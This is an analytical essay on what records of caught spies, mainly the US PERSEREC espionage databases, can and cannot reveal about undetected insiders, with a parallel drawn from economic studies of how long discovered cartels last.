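# What caught insiders can and cannot tell us about undetected betrayal

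## What does a list of caught insiders leave out?

An insider is a person who can misuse the access and trust an organization has given them, such as an official who sells secrets to a foreign power or a bookkeeper who embezzles. Researchers know about insiders who betray that trust mostly from case files, which exist only because somebody caught the offender. The files therefore cannot show directly how many offenders were never caught, or how common betrayal is. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem, because they give models access to code, files and networks and learn of misuse from the cases their own checks detect.

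American security training offers a reassuring answer for espionage. *Be Aware*, a page on the military careers site Military.com, lists four ways spies are caught: sources inside the foreign intelligence service report them, routine counterintelligence monitoring detects them, a friend or spouse tips off the authorities, or they make mistakes. According to the page, a spy whom no foreign source reports still faces "a strong likelihood of detection through routine counterintelligence operations". Two figures support this. Of the Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage or attempted espionage over a 20-year period, 26% had not yet done any damage, and 47% were in their first year of betrayal.

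### Where the 26% and the 47% come from

Military.com reprinted, with light edits, a much older government text called *Treason 101*. It was already a chapter of the Western Region Security Office's *Employees' Guide to Security Responsibilities* in January 2003, and two companion pieces carry the byline of the Security Research Center at the Defense Security Service, a Defense Department agency. One of these, Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, almost certainly contains the source of both figures. It sorts 148 American spies by how long their espionage lasted. Thirty-nine failed at the first attempt, 30 more lasted less than a year, 46 lasted between one and five years, and 33 lasted five years or more. The 39 who failed at the first attempt are 26% of the total, and together with the 30 who lasted less than a year they make up 47%. The larger figure therefore includes the smaller one,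 and adding them to get 73% counts 39 people twice.

The description of the group changed between the table and the training text. Fischer's 148 were all the Americans her center could find in open sources who had been arrested and convicted of espionage between 1945 and 1998, whether or not they held clearances. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, a later study of much the same cases, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) found that a quarter of the spies held no clearance when they began, so restricting the group to people with clearances matters. Military.com's version still refers to "the past 20 years", although the count covered more than 50 years and ended in 1998.

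The training text reports the 47% as a measure of how soon spies were in custody, but Fischer's table measures how long the spying lasted. The two are the same for a spy who stops only when arrested. However, a clerk who sold documents for six months, stopped, and was caught by the FBI 15 years later would be listed under "less than 1 year", even though nobody caught him in his first year. The table doesn't make clear how many of the 69 are cases like this.

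A careful editor could fix these labeling errors, but the figures still wouldn't support a "strong likelihood of detection," because both percentages are shares of the people arrested. They describe only how early those arrests came. A would-be spy, or the official who has to stop him, needs to know how likely a person who spies is to be arrested.

Suppose the United States had 150 spies in those decades and caught 148 of them. If the table is accurate, 69 of the 150, or 46%, were caught within a year, and the training text is right. Now suppose there were 1,480 spies and nine in ten were never caught. The files on the 148 would be the same, and the share of them caught within a year would still be 47%, but a new spy's chance of being caught within a year would be under 5%. The figure can even rise as counterintelligence gets worse. If investigators had been unable to catch any spy who lasted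 more than a year, the 79 longer careers would be missing from the table, and the share caught in the first year would rise from 47% to 100%.

*Treason 101* makes one argument that doesn't depend on the percentages. American counterintelligence knows who many of the foreign intelligence officers in the country are, where they live and how they work, so an amateur who approaches one of them may walk into surveillance. That is a decent reason to think that volunteering this way is dangerous, but it has little bearing on a spy whom a professional service recruits and handles with care.

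The official literature is also divided on how readily spies are caught. *Treason 101* opens with Robert Lipka, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, as a warning that a traitor is never safe. But the authorities arrested him in 1996, 30 years after he left the agency and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence, so he is equally an example of a traitor who avoided arrest for decades. According to *Espionage*, a leaflet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), spies do get caught, "but often only after much damage has already been done". In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, the other companion piece, Heuer repeated the 26% and 47% figures and called the risk of capture very high, but conceded that one cannot know how many undiscovered spies are active. If he is right about that, the arrests cannot support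 his judgment about the risk.

### One count, many base rates

A short identity shows what a count of caught insiders can and cannot settle:

cases caught = people with access × base rate × detection rate

The base rate is the share of the trusted population that betrays the trust, caught or not. The detection rate is the share of all offenders who are ever caught. Both must cover the same people and period as the count.

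If an organization gives 100,000 people access and has caught 20 of them, the rate of betrayal multiplied by the rate of detection must be 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. Any pair of rates with that product is consistent with those 20 cases.

| If the detection rate is | offenders number | the base rate is | and the uncaught number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.02% | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.04% | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.2% | 180 |
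| 1% | 2,000 | 2% | 1,980 |

If the organization catches every offender, one employee in 5,000 is disloyal. If it catches one in ten, the figure is one in 500. The 20 names and their biographies are the same at every detection rate, so studying them more closely does not help. The number caught depends on both the base rate and the detection rate, and both are unknown. Unless some of the 20 are innocent, the base rate is at least 0.02%, but the count gives no useful upper limit.

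Changes over time have the same ambiguity. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, counted 24 known spies who began in the 1970s and 48 who began in the 1980s. They wrote that espionage might have doubled, but that the Carter administration had also begun to prosecute spies aggressively in 1977 and counterintelligence had improved. In terms of the identity, the increase may reflect a rise in the base rate, the detection rate, the share of detected spies whom the government prosecuted, or all three.

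Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, assembled 139 Americans officially charged with spying and noted that the list left out undetected traitors. Yet on the next page they put the share of people with access who ever commit treason at "fewer than .001 per cent". The share caught is the share who commit treason multiplied by the fraction of traitors who are caught, so a count of known traitors can yield the rate of treason only if nearly all traitors are known. If .001% were caught, and the authorities caught one traitor in ten, then .01% committed treason. That is still tiny, and their broader point that betrayal is rare may well hold.

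The first term of the identity, "people with access", is also hard to count. The obvious stand-in is the number of security clearances. Herbig and Wiskoff reported that this number fell at the Defense Department from 4.3 million in 1985 to 2.1 million in 2000, so the same number of arrests per year would imply about twice the rate in 2000. Clearance counts also leave out the quarter of known spies who had no clearance. Some of them relied on memory or on papers stockpiled from an earlier job, others relied on a friend or relative with a clearance, and some stole documents.

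### Who is missing from a public list

Compilers of spy lists have openly acknowledged that their lists are incomplete. Herbig and Wiskoff called their 150 cases an open-source subset of all the espionage that American citizens committed, and wrote that the size of the rest was impossible to know. The missing cases are of four kinds, and filling each gap would require different evidence.

Some offenders are never noticed, so no one can give a real example. Espionage is easy to miss because a spy can copy a document and leave the original in place. Heuer observed that an employee can now commit espionage at a computer while appearing to work.

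In other cases the organization notices harm but cannot trace it to a person. In 1977 William Kampiles, a 23-year-old trainee at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), stole a top-secret manual for the KH-11, then the most advanced American reconnaissance satellite, and sold it to a Soviet military attaché for $3,000. Herbig and Wiskoff recounted that when the agency searched for its other copies, it found 13 missing, including his. The other 12 may have been sold to foreign buyers, shredded without a record, or misplaced. One thief may have taken several. Unexplained losses are therefore a useful warning, but we cannot infer the number of offenders from them.

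A third group is offenders whom the authorities identified but kept quiet about. Prosecution means discussing secrets in open court, and for much of the Cold War American agencies preferred letting a spy go to revealing secrets. Under a secret 1954 agreement with the Justice Department, the CIA alone decided whether to refer employees suspected of crimes, including espionage, for investigation. The agreement lasted until President Ford ended it in 1976. Herbig and Wiskoff found it unsurprising that few cases of espionage by intelligence employees surfaced while it was in force.

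William Weisband's case shows how much could stay hidden. He was an Army officer working at the NSA, and in 1946 he told the Soviets that the Americans were reading some of their cables. By Herbig and Wiskoff's account, the FBI identified him in 1953 from those same cables. Prosecutors would not reveal the source in court, and he served a year in jail for contempt. Poteat (2017), in *Counterintelligence and Domestic Intel*, wrote that prosecuting a spy can be harder than finding one, and that "any number have gone free".

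Because of these cases, "caught" means different things to different readers. If the security office at the organization with 200 offenders and 20 names on its public list had quietly dismissed another 20 offenders, it would calculate a detection rate of 20%, while an outsider who somehow knew the true total would calculate 10%.

The last group is spies who will be caught after the list closes. Lipka, for example, could not have been in the dataset that Wood and Wiskoff closed in June 1991. He had left the NSA about a quarter of a century earlier but was not arrested until five years after the dataset closed. On the day a list closes, nobody can tell a spy like Lipka from one who will die undiscovered, and only waiting will show the difference. Waiting helps much less with spies who have been secretly identified, because their names come out only if somebody opens a file.

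### What selection and time do to the cases that remain

The missing cases matter more because the known ones are not a random sample of all offenders. Some kinds of case are more likely than others to end up on the list, so the list misrepresents the whole, a distortion statisticians call selection bias. It may have distorted Fischer's main finding, that most American spies are volunteers. Of the 140 spies whose route into espionage she tabulated, 87 volunteered, foreign services recruited 29, and friends or family drew in the rest. Yet almost 40% of the volunteers on her list failed at the first attempt, against 7% of the foreign services' recruits, which suggests that volunteers are easier to catch. If the authorities caught half of all volunteers and a tenth of those recruits, the true numbers would be 174 volunteers and 290 recruits, and her conclusion would be backwards. Those two rates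 are invented, but nothing in the list rules them out.

Discovery lag is the time from the start of the wrongdoing to its discovery. Lipka's was more than 30 years, although his last contact with Soviet intelligence came 22 years before his arrest. A lag can be much longer than the crime, so a table of how long spies were active doesn't show how long they went unnoticed.

Lags also cause right truncation, which means that a dataset omits every case not yet discovered when it closed. A spy who began in 1950 had some 40 years to get into Wood and Wiskoff's list, but one who began in 1988 had about three, so the late 1980s could contribute only spies who were caught quickly. Wood and Wiskoff acknowledged in a footnote that spies from earlier decades might still come to light, with a higher probability for more recent decades, but judged that only a large number of them would alter the findings.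 Truncation makes security services look faster at catching recent spies than they are, because the slow cases are missing. Fischer's table, which closed in 1998, has the same defect, and this pushes the 26% and the 47% upward by an unknown amount.

The training text needed the yearly chance of detection, which is the probability that an offender who is still uncaught will be caught in the next year. Statisticians call this a hazard. If it is 10% and 200 spies start together, the authorities catch about 20 in the first year and 18 in the second (a tenth of the 180 still free), and roughly 70 remain at large after ten years. This calculation requires the total number of spies, both caught and uncaught, which a list of arrests does not include.

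## What does the American record of caught spies contain?

The fullest public list of Americans caught spying comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office in the Defense Department. The department founded it in 1986, a year after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy cryptographic radioman who had spied for 20 years. PERSEREC has since published four unclassified reports on the same database. The database covered 117 people in Wood and Wiskoff (1992), 150 in Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), 173 in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), and 209 in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017).

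### Who gets onto the list

PERSEREC's researchers worked mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and other people's collections of cases. They checked classified investigative files for some missing details, but the published reports use only unclassified information.

The list includes some people who were never convicted of espionage. Of the 150 people in the 2002 report, Herbig and Wiskoff counted 114 who had been convicted of espionage, attempted espionage or conspiracy to commit it, or had admitted that they meant to spy. Four killed themselves before their trial or sentencing was over. Another 14 were never prosecuted despite clear evidence, because they defected, died early in the investigation, or received immunity, a discharge or permission to retire. The other 18 were indicted for espionage but prosecuted for a lesser offense after a plea bargain. By 2017 the list also included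 people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power, if evidence showed that they had collected information and passed it on or meant to.

The researchers left out people who had, for example, kept classified documents at home, unless there was evidence that they intended to spy. This meant judging intent, and Herbig and Wiskoff conceded that the offenders themselves may not know what they intended. The 2002 edition also moved wartime spies into a separate database, so Weisband, the Soviet spy at the NSA, isn't among the 150.

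The 2008 and 2017 reports, like the earlier ones, acknowledge that some cases are unpublished or undiscovered. In 2008 Herbig also warned that her chart of active spies per year "may reveal more about espionage prosecutions than about espionage itself". A companion volume to the 2008 report, classified Secret, draws on government files that outsiders cannot see.

The 2017 report sorts the 209 people by when they began and by how long their spying lasted:

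| Length of spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Across all three periods, the authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 spies, or 26%, the same share as in Fischer's older table. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last. Herbig called this "a heartening finding for counterespionage", but the recent spies who take longest to catch may still be missing from the data.

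The number of people recorded as having begun spying in the 1980s has grown since the first report. In 1992, Wood and Wiskoff listed 48, of whom 28 had failed at the first attempt and 20 had passed information. The 2017 table lists 74, of whom 29 had failed and 45 had passed information. All but one of the 26 net additions had therefore passed information, and the share who failed at the first attempt fell from 58% to 39%.

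Some of the 26 were late discoveries. Others may have entered because the rules widened or a source became available, and the published totals don't separate these. But the pattern is consistent with bungled attempts becoming public quickly and successful ones taking years to surface. Wood and Wiskoff said a large number of later discoveries would change their findings, and an increase of more than half is arguably such a number. Herbig and Wiskoff called the 1980s the "decade of the unsuccessful spy". The decade still has the highest interception rate of the three periods, but its successful spies now outnumber the intercepted ones by about three to two.

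### How the spies came to light

Taylor and Snow's article and Herbig's 2017 report don't show what share of the list each of the training text's four routes accounts for: a source inside the foreign service, routine monitoring, a tip from someone close, or the spy's own mistake. Taylor and Snow devoted a large part of their article to how spies got caught but didn't give this breakdown. Herbig wrote that PERSEREC collected details on how people were caught where it could, but none of the tables in her report is devoted to the question.

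Part of the difficulty is that the ways spies were caught overlap. According to Taylor and Snow, at least 16 of their 139 spies had telephoned or walked into the Soviet Embassy since 1976 to offer secrets. In every case the FBI noticed, met the volunteer, bought what he had and arrested him. These cases make up about 12% of the list, which is the nearest figure to a minimum share caught by monitoring. But Taylor and Snow present them as an example of bad tradecraft, so the same 16 people could equally be counted as caught through their own mistakes.

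Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, is just as hard to classify. He made a glaring mistake by paying $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of $62,000. Yet the FBI did not identify him until March 1993, though it was looking for a traitor in the CIA as early as 1987. It had dropped the search in 1989 and resumed it in 1991. Walker is easier to classify, because his former wife reported him.

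Secrecy is the other difficulty, because a government with a source inside a foreign service will want to hide the fact. Herbig noted that public accounts are often deliberately vague about counterintelligence. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, was arrested in 1996. According to the public account, he did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995, which led to surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances. About ten years later he used his son to contact Russian intelligence from prison, and the Russians pressed him for details of how he thought he might have been caught, hoping to find out whether one of their own people had betrayed him. If the Russians couldn't tell whether an informer had exposed Nicholson, a researcher relying on press reports is unlikely to be able to. Any tally built from open sources would probably undercount spies exposed from inside the foreign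 service.

Even without the shares, we can see that the way spies get caught affects which ones are on the list. Undercover agents are good at catching people who go looking for a buyer and approach the wrong one. In the 1980s, 28 of the 72 spies whose method is known began by contacting a foreign embassy, and the FBI was watching the embassies they were likely to choose. Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a Washington transcription firm, took home classified testimony that he was supposed to destroy and visited the Soviet Military Office. FBI agents saw him arrive and then called him, posing as Soviets. In 1985 Edward Buchanan, a student in Air Force training, offered secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets. Air Force investigators ran a sting and found that he had no secrets to sell because his clearance hadn't come through yet.

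Herbig described an influx of such "wannabe" spies during the 1980s, mostly young men with a high school education and a junior military job. Wood and Wiskoff had already found that the authorities stopped 10 of the 13 spies in the three lowest enlisted grades on their first attempt to spy, 13 of the 30 in the next three grades, and none of the 11 who were senior sergeants, chiefs or warrant officers. The senior spies may have made fewer mistakes because they were more experienced, or they may have had better opportunities or more help from a professional foreign service. Whichever explanation is right, a junior spy's first attempt often puts him on the list within days, whereas a senior spy gets onto it only if something exposes him later.

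A sting can also add people to the record whom no foreign service contacted. Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist who retired in 2011, drew the FBI's attention with a holiday in Belarus and his posts about it. The FBI then sent him a letter from a fictitious Russian named Vladimir. Hoffman agreed to help within hours and left classified information for Vladimir. He was plainly willing to betray his country, but nobody knows whether he would have done so without the letter. Whether to count him in an estimate of how many people betray their country unprompted is therefore unclear.

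### A changing definition of a spy

Most of the 209 people gave a foreign government protected defense information, or tried to, which Herbig called classic espionage. This category includes 94% of those who began before 1980, 95% of those who began in the 1980s, and 78% of those who began from 1990 on. The remaining cases, roughly four, four and fifteen people in the three periods, involve leaks, unregistered work for foreign governments, export violations and economic espionage.

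John Reece Roth, for example, was an emeritus professor of physics in his seventies who worked on an Air Force drone contract. He let Chinese and Iranian graduate students join the research after being warned that this was illegal. Marc Knapp, an unemployed collector of military hardware, offered a fighter jet for $3.25 million to an undercover federal agent posing as a buyer for Iran. No organization had trusted Knapp with access to the jet, so we can learn little from his case about how often trusted people betray their employers.

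Prosecutors are responsible for some of this change. The espionage statutes require stricter proof of what a defendant knew and intended than the law on unregistered foreign agents does. Herbig suggested that this may explain why, since 2001, twice as many people have faced the foreign-agent charge as in any earlier decade. Leak prosecutions have also been unusually frequent since 2009, so an official who gave secrets to a reporter in 2010 is more likely to be on the list than one who did the same in 1975.

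The additions changed the statistics on recent spies. In 2008 Herbig counted 37 people who had begun spying since 1990. Of these, 37% held no clearance and 84% had passed information. By 2017 the group had grown to 67, of whom 44% held no clearance and 72% had passed information. Herbig attributed the higher share without clearances partly to the growing variety of offenses. The later count also covers eight more years, so the figures don't show how much of either change came from the definition and how much from the spies themselves.

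### Traits that get people caught

The 1992 report contains the best evidence of what makes a spy easy to catch, because Wood and Wiskoff compared the 35 people intercepted at the first attempt with the 82 who passed information. The intercepted group had a median age of 23, against 31 for the others. Seventy percent were single, separated or divorced, while two-thirds of the others were married. Public sources recorded heavy drinking or illegal drug use for 49% of the intercepted group and 27% of the others. The intercepted group was less likely to have foreign relatives, at 17% against 44%.

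The authorities eventually identified all 117, so the comparison cannot describe spies who were never found. It also reflects one unusual decade, since 28 of the 35 failures came in the 1980s. But if the differences between quickly and slowly caught spies also hold between slowly caught and uncaught ones, the list contains too many young men with drinking problems and too few married people in their thirties with relatives abroad.

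An invented example shows how misleading a record of caught spies could be. An organization has 10,000 employees, 2,000 of whom drink heavily. One percent of the heavy drinkers and 1% of everyone else sell secrets, so drinking has no connection with betrayal. There are 20 spies who drink heavily and 80 who don't. But the heavy drinkers are careless, and the security office catches 60% of the spies among them and 15% of the other spies, which is 12 from each group. Half the known spies drink heavily, compared with a fifth of the workforce, so the office wrongly concludes that heavy drinkers are four times as likely as other employees to betray it.

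The error is easy to see if we apply the identity from the previous section to each group separately and divide one by the other:

ratio of known spies per employee = ratio of base rates × ratio of detection rates

In the example, the left side is 4, the ratio of base rates is 1, and the ratio of detection rates is 4. The office sees only the left side, so it cannot tell this organization from one where drinkers really are four times as likely to spy and everyone is equally easy to catch.

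The figures for the invented office included how many loyal employees drank, but PERSEREC's database covers only offenders. This separate problem would remain even if the authorities caught every spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one of the behaviors or conditions that count against people when the government decides whether to grant clearances. But they cautioned that these issues cannot predict espionage by themselves, because they are common among cleared people and espionage is rare.

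For example, suppose 20 of 100,000 people with access are spies, and 16 of the spies (80%) have some trait. A list of the spies would look the same however common the trait is among loyal employees. If 20% of loyal employees have it, that is about 20,000 people, and only one person in 1,250 with the trait is a spy, which is still four times the average rate. If 80% of loyal employees have it, people with the trait are no more likely to be spies than anyone else.

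The same doubt applies to the idea that a personal crisis triggers espionage. In 2008 Herbig reported that 57 of the 173 spies, or 33%, had gone through a crisis in the six to eight months before they began. The definition of a crisis is broad enough to include a new relationship as well as divorce and death, and much of the data is missing. The figure means little unless it can be compared with the share of loyal employees who have such an event over a similar period.

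Gaps in the sources make these comparisons even harder. Wood and Wiskoff recorded heavy drinking or drug use only where a public source definitely established it, so a spy who received little press coverage may appear sober only because the evidence is missing. Taylor and Snow noted that there are several books about Walker and Ames but almost nothing about some other spies. A researcher who compared interviews with loyal employees to press reports on spies would be measuring two different things.

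Herbig and Wiskoff made one comparison with people outside their list. Naturalized citizens were 17% of their spies but 3.8% of the American population in 2000. The relevant comparison is with people who had similar access, and the share of naturalized citizens among them may differ from the share in the whole population. Investigators also treat foreign ties as a security concern, so they may watch people with such ties more closely, which would make the list exaggerate the risk from foreign-born employees. But spies with foreign relatives were less likely to fail at the first attempt, which suggests that some of them were harder to catch. That would make the list understate the risk, and the list doesn't show which effect is larger.

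A better study would compare the known spies with colleagues presumed loyal who held the same jobs in the same years, and would collect the same information about both groups in the same way. That would show which traits are unusually common among caught spies. It still couldn't separate the traits that lead people to betray from those that get them caught, because any undetected spies in the sample would be counted as loyal.

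## What does a long delay before discovery say about detection?

In PERSEREC's 2017 report, the share of known spies who kept going for five years or more fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 26% in the 1980s and 18% from 1990 on. Two things explain most of this decline. Failed first attempts became more common, and some recent spies had not yet surfaced when the data closed. Herbig found the decline "heartening", but it is weaker evidence than it looks that American security services now end spying careers much sooner than they used to.

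### Why the share of long careers fell

The first drop, from 37% to 26%, comes from failed attempts. Someone the authorities stop before he passes anything cannot have a long career, but he still counts in the total, and there were many more such people in the 1980s than before. Among those who did pass information, the 1980s group was no less likely to last five years or more (42%) than the earlier group (40%).

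Whatever caused the extra interceptions, they don't show that the authorities became faster at finding spies who had got past the first delivery.

The second drop remains after this adjustment. Of the 48 people who began from 1990 on and passed information, only 12, or 25%, lasted five years or more. But the data are right-truncated. The list closed in 2015, so a spy who began in 2012 could not appear on it with a five-year career. Herbig noted this problem in the 2008 edition, writing that the proportions for the recent group might change as more of its offenders came to light.

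### Correcting for spies who had not surfaced by 2015

PERSEREC's reports don't estimate how much of the second drop is due to truncation. The rough estimate below is original to this report and uses only their published figures. It is based on what the table would look like if detection had never changed.

This assumes that spying continues until discovery and that the same number of people begin spying each year. It also assumes that the yearly chance of detection is constant, so the times to discovery follow an exponential distribution, and that the average time to discovery, m, is the same in every period.

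Under these assumptions, the chance that a spy lasts more than five years is e^(−5/m). In the two older groups, 44 of the 107 people who passed information (41%) lasted that long, so m is about 5.6 years and the yearly chance of detection is about 16%.

Now take a spy who began W years before the list closed. The chance that he is on the list at all is 1 − e^(−W/m). The chance that he is on it with a career of five years or more is e^(−5/m) − e^(−W/m), or zero if he began less than five years before the close. Adding up over all the starting dates in a period gives the share of long careers that we should see on the list:

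expected share = sum of (e^(−5/m) − e^(−W/m)) ÷ sum of (1 − e^(−W/m))

The upper sum leaves out anyone who began less than five years before the close. The expected share is 29% for people who began ten years before the close. It is only 10% for those who began six years before, although by assumption 41% of them will turn out to have lasted five years.

| Began | Passed information | Spied 5 years or more | Observed share | Expected share if detection never changed |
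|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 41% |
| 1980–1989 | 45 | 19 | 42% | 41% |
| 1990–2015 | 48 | 12 | 25% | 31% |

Truncation alone would lower the last group's share from 41% to 31%, which would account for about 10 points of the 16-point gap between it and the older groups. The remaining 6 points could easily be chance, because with 48 people one standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 7 points.

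So the figures are compatible with detection having improved since 1947, but also with no improvement. If the average time to discovery had fallen from 5.6 years to 4.5, the expected share for the last group would be 25%, the same as in Herbig's table. The trend is too weak to justify calling it "heartening".

### How the assumptions could fail

The assumption that spying continues until discovery is false for some of the people on the list, such as Robert Lipka, who stopped long before his arrest. An appendix to the 2017 report gives the year each of the 209 people began and the date of arrest. Of the 142 who began before 1990, 54 were arrested at least five years after they started, but only 44 spied for that long, so at least ten had stopped before they were arrested. If former spies also take years to be discovered, truncation removes some short careers as well as long ones from the recent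 group, and it affects the share less than the table suggests.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance of discovery is also doubtful, but it causes an error in the opposite direction. With an average of 5.6 years, only about three of the 107 spies should have gone undiscovered for more than 20 years, but by the dates in the appendix, 18 did. They include Larry Chin, who began working for China in 1952 and was free until 1985, and George Trofimoff, who spied for the Soviet Union from 1969 and was free until 2000. The table also contains more careers of under a year than a constant rate predicts. We would expect these extra short and long careers if some spies are easy to catch and others are very hard. In that case, more of the recent long careers are still missing from the table than the calculation allows for.

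The last group also has a different mix of cases, including more leaks, which are exposed when a newspaper publishes them. If such cases come to light sooner, the share of long careers will fall even if the authorities find classic spies no faster than before. Nobody knows how many people began in each year, either. If more of the recent ones began late in the period, truncation has a larger effect.

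We can check the main conclusion without any of these assumptions by splitting the last group into people who began in the 1990s and people who began from 2000 on. Of the 74 people who began in the 1980s, 25 (34%) were arrested five years or more after they started. The same was true of eight of the 28 who began in the 1990s (29%) and at most five of the 39 who began from 2000 on (13%). These counts include the failed attempts, and measure the time to arrest, not the length of the spying. So most of the fall is among people who had 15 years or less to be found. The 1990s starters, who had at least that long, had long delays about as often as the 1980s starters.

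### What happened when the authors waited

The 2008 and 2017 editions used the same three starting periods, so we can see how the older groups changed over nine more years. The first group grew from 66 people to 68 and the second from 70 to 74. All six net additions are in the row for spies who lasted five years or more, and every other row is unchanged. At least three of the six were late arrests. Ben-Ami Kadish began passing information to Israel in 1979 and was arrested in 2008. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers began working for Cuba in 1980 and were arrested in 2009.

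The 2008 edition also allows a small test of the calculation. At that point, 31 people were known to have begun since 1990 and passed information. With the list closing in July 2007, the same method predicts that 25% of them would have had long careers, and seven of the 31, or 23%, did. It also predicts that about 11 more people who had already begun would become known by the end of 2015, and the appendix lists nine. This agreement is closer than I would expect from such a crude method, and it is partly accidental. The nine include John Reece Roth, the physicist convicted over his drone research, whose offense the older editions might not have counted.

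The method implies that in 2015 there were about 14 people who had started spying since 1990, had passed information and had not yet surfaced. It also implies that about ten of them would turn out to have lasted five years or more. Peter Debbins, a former Army Special Forces officer whom the FBI arrested in August 2020, fits this description. He pleaded guilty to conspiring with Russian military intelligence from December 1996 to January 2011. His 14 years belong in the bottom row of Herbig's last column, but a 2017 count could not have included them. One case doesn't confirm a forecast of 14, but about 12 of those people should have surfaced by now, so a recount under the 2017 rules would be a fair test of the method.

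### Why lags cannot reveal the spies who are never caught

All of this evidence, including the 16% annual chance of detection, comes from people who were eventually caught. It therefore can't show that nearly all spies get caught, even though only about one in a hundred would last 25 years if every spy faced that 16% chance.

Suppose that N people betray an organization, and that the authorities could ever catch only a fraction c of them. The rest leave no trace. Let f(t) be the share of the catchable ones whom the authorities find t years after they begin, and F(W) the share whom they find within W years. Then, after W years:

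number caught with a lag of t = N × c × f(t)

number caught in all = N × c × F(W)

share of the caught with a lag of t = f(t) ÷ F(W)

Both N and c cancel. The lags of the caught have the same distribution whether c is 100% or 1%.

For example, one agency might have 100 spies, all catchable, while another has 1,000, 900 of whom it can never catch. If the catchable spies take an average of 5.6 years to discover, then after 25 years each agency will have caught about 99, with the same pattern of delays before discovery.

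Medical researchers can estimate what fraction of patients a treatment has cured because they enroll the patients first and then watch who relapses. A study of caught spies includes only the equivalent of the relapsed patients, so it can't estimate what fraction of spies are never caught. The delays before discovery measure how quickly a service finds the spies it is able to catch, and a service can find those quickly while missing almost all the others.

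### What economists learned from cartels

The same problem arises with cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices, and economists have studied it more carefully than students of espionage have. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, calculated how long each conspiracy in a large sample of American Justice Department cases had lasted. From these durations and a statistical model of how conspiracies begin and end, they estimated that the authorities have at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a conspiracy in a given year.

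Later writers often dropped the words "at most", which matter. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, showed why a duration can give only an upper limit. In their basic model, new cartels form at a constant rate and all cartels are alike. In any year, a cartel may collapse by itself because its members cheat or the market changes, or the authorities may discover and end it. A collapsed cartel can be discovered only in the year it collapses.

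If every cartel has the same chance of ending each year, the number still operating falls by the same proportion with each year of age. The authorities can only discover cartels that are still operating, so the number discovered at each age falls at the same rate, and discovered cartels last as long, on average, as cartels in general. Harrington and Wei pointed out that this contradicts the common view that discovered cartels must be unrepresentative. But from this rate we can work out only the total chance that a cartel ends, by collapse or discovery, and not how much of that chance is due to discovery.

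When the chance of discovery is the same for an active cartel and for one that has just collapsed, their result takes a simple form:

share never discovered = 1 − (yearly chance of discovery ÷ yearly chance of ending)

With a 15% yearly chance of ending, discovered cartels last 6.7 years on average in every row of this table:

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels never discovered |
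|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.5% | 8.1% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 13.7% | 90% |
| 0.15% | 14.9% | 99% |

Several published arguments had tacitly assumed the first row. Harrington and Wei listed studies of the right level of fines that treated 15% as the yearly chance of being caught and convicted, and they admitted that one of the two of them had made the same mistake. Other arguments treated the figure as the share of conspiracies that are ever caught. A brief that economists and professors submitted to an American appeals court in 2014 cited this research for the claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. The claim may be true, but the durations are equally consistent with almost no conspiracies escaping detection and with almost all escaping it.

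This result is in one respect more discouraging than the proof about uncatchable spies, in which the undetected offenders were a separate class of people. In the cartel model, every cartel has some chance of being found, but we still can't tell what share escapes, because offenders can quit. Spies can quit too, and a man who sells documents for three years and then takes a job elsewhere is much harder to find. The parallel isn't exact, since Lipka's case shows that the authorities can find a spy long after he stops, whereas the model allows them only a year.

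The average duration of known cartels is hard to interpret when cartels differ in how easily they are discovered or collapse. Cartels that are easy to discover are overrepresented among known cases, and discovery cuts them short, so known cartels look shorter-lived than the rest. But cartels that collapse easily tend to disappear before anyone notices them, which makes known cartels look longer-lived. Harrington and Wei found that known cases can either understate or overstate average duration, whereas Bryant and Eckard had suggested that caught cartels are, if anything, shorter-lived than uncaught ones.

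They then tried 81 combinations of averages and spreads for the two risks. In most of these, the average duration of discovered cartels was within 20% of the true average, and the largest error was an overestimate of about 34%. They estimated from real cases that a cartel has a 17% chance of ending in a given year, from either cause. Such corrections depend on assumptions about how the risks vary between cartels, and they improve estimates of how long cartels last but not of how many escape detection.

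### When a change in lags does carry information

A change in durations after a known policy change can be more informative than the durations themselves. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels with an Application to Evaluating Competition Policy*, studied how an antitrust authority that sees only the cartels it catches could tell whether a new policy was reducing the total number. The number caught is an ambiguous measure because, with better detection, the authority catches a larger share of cartels but fewer cartels exist, so the number of cases can go up or down.

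In the model, many industries get occasional chances to form a cartel. A member can make a quick profit by undercutting the others, and a cartel can break up during a boom because that is when the temptation is greatest. Cartels are fragile and short-lived in industries where a member can gain a lot by cheating.

Suppose that the chance of conviction rises. Belonging to a cartel becomes less valuable, and the most fragile cartels collapse at once. The authority then draws its cases from the remaining cartels, which tend to last longer. Better detection therefore raises the average duration of discovered cartels in the short run. The average then falls as the tougher policy shortens the lives of the surviving cartels.

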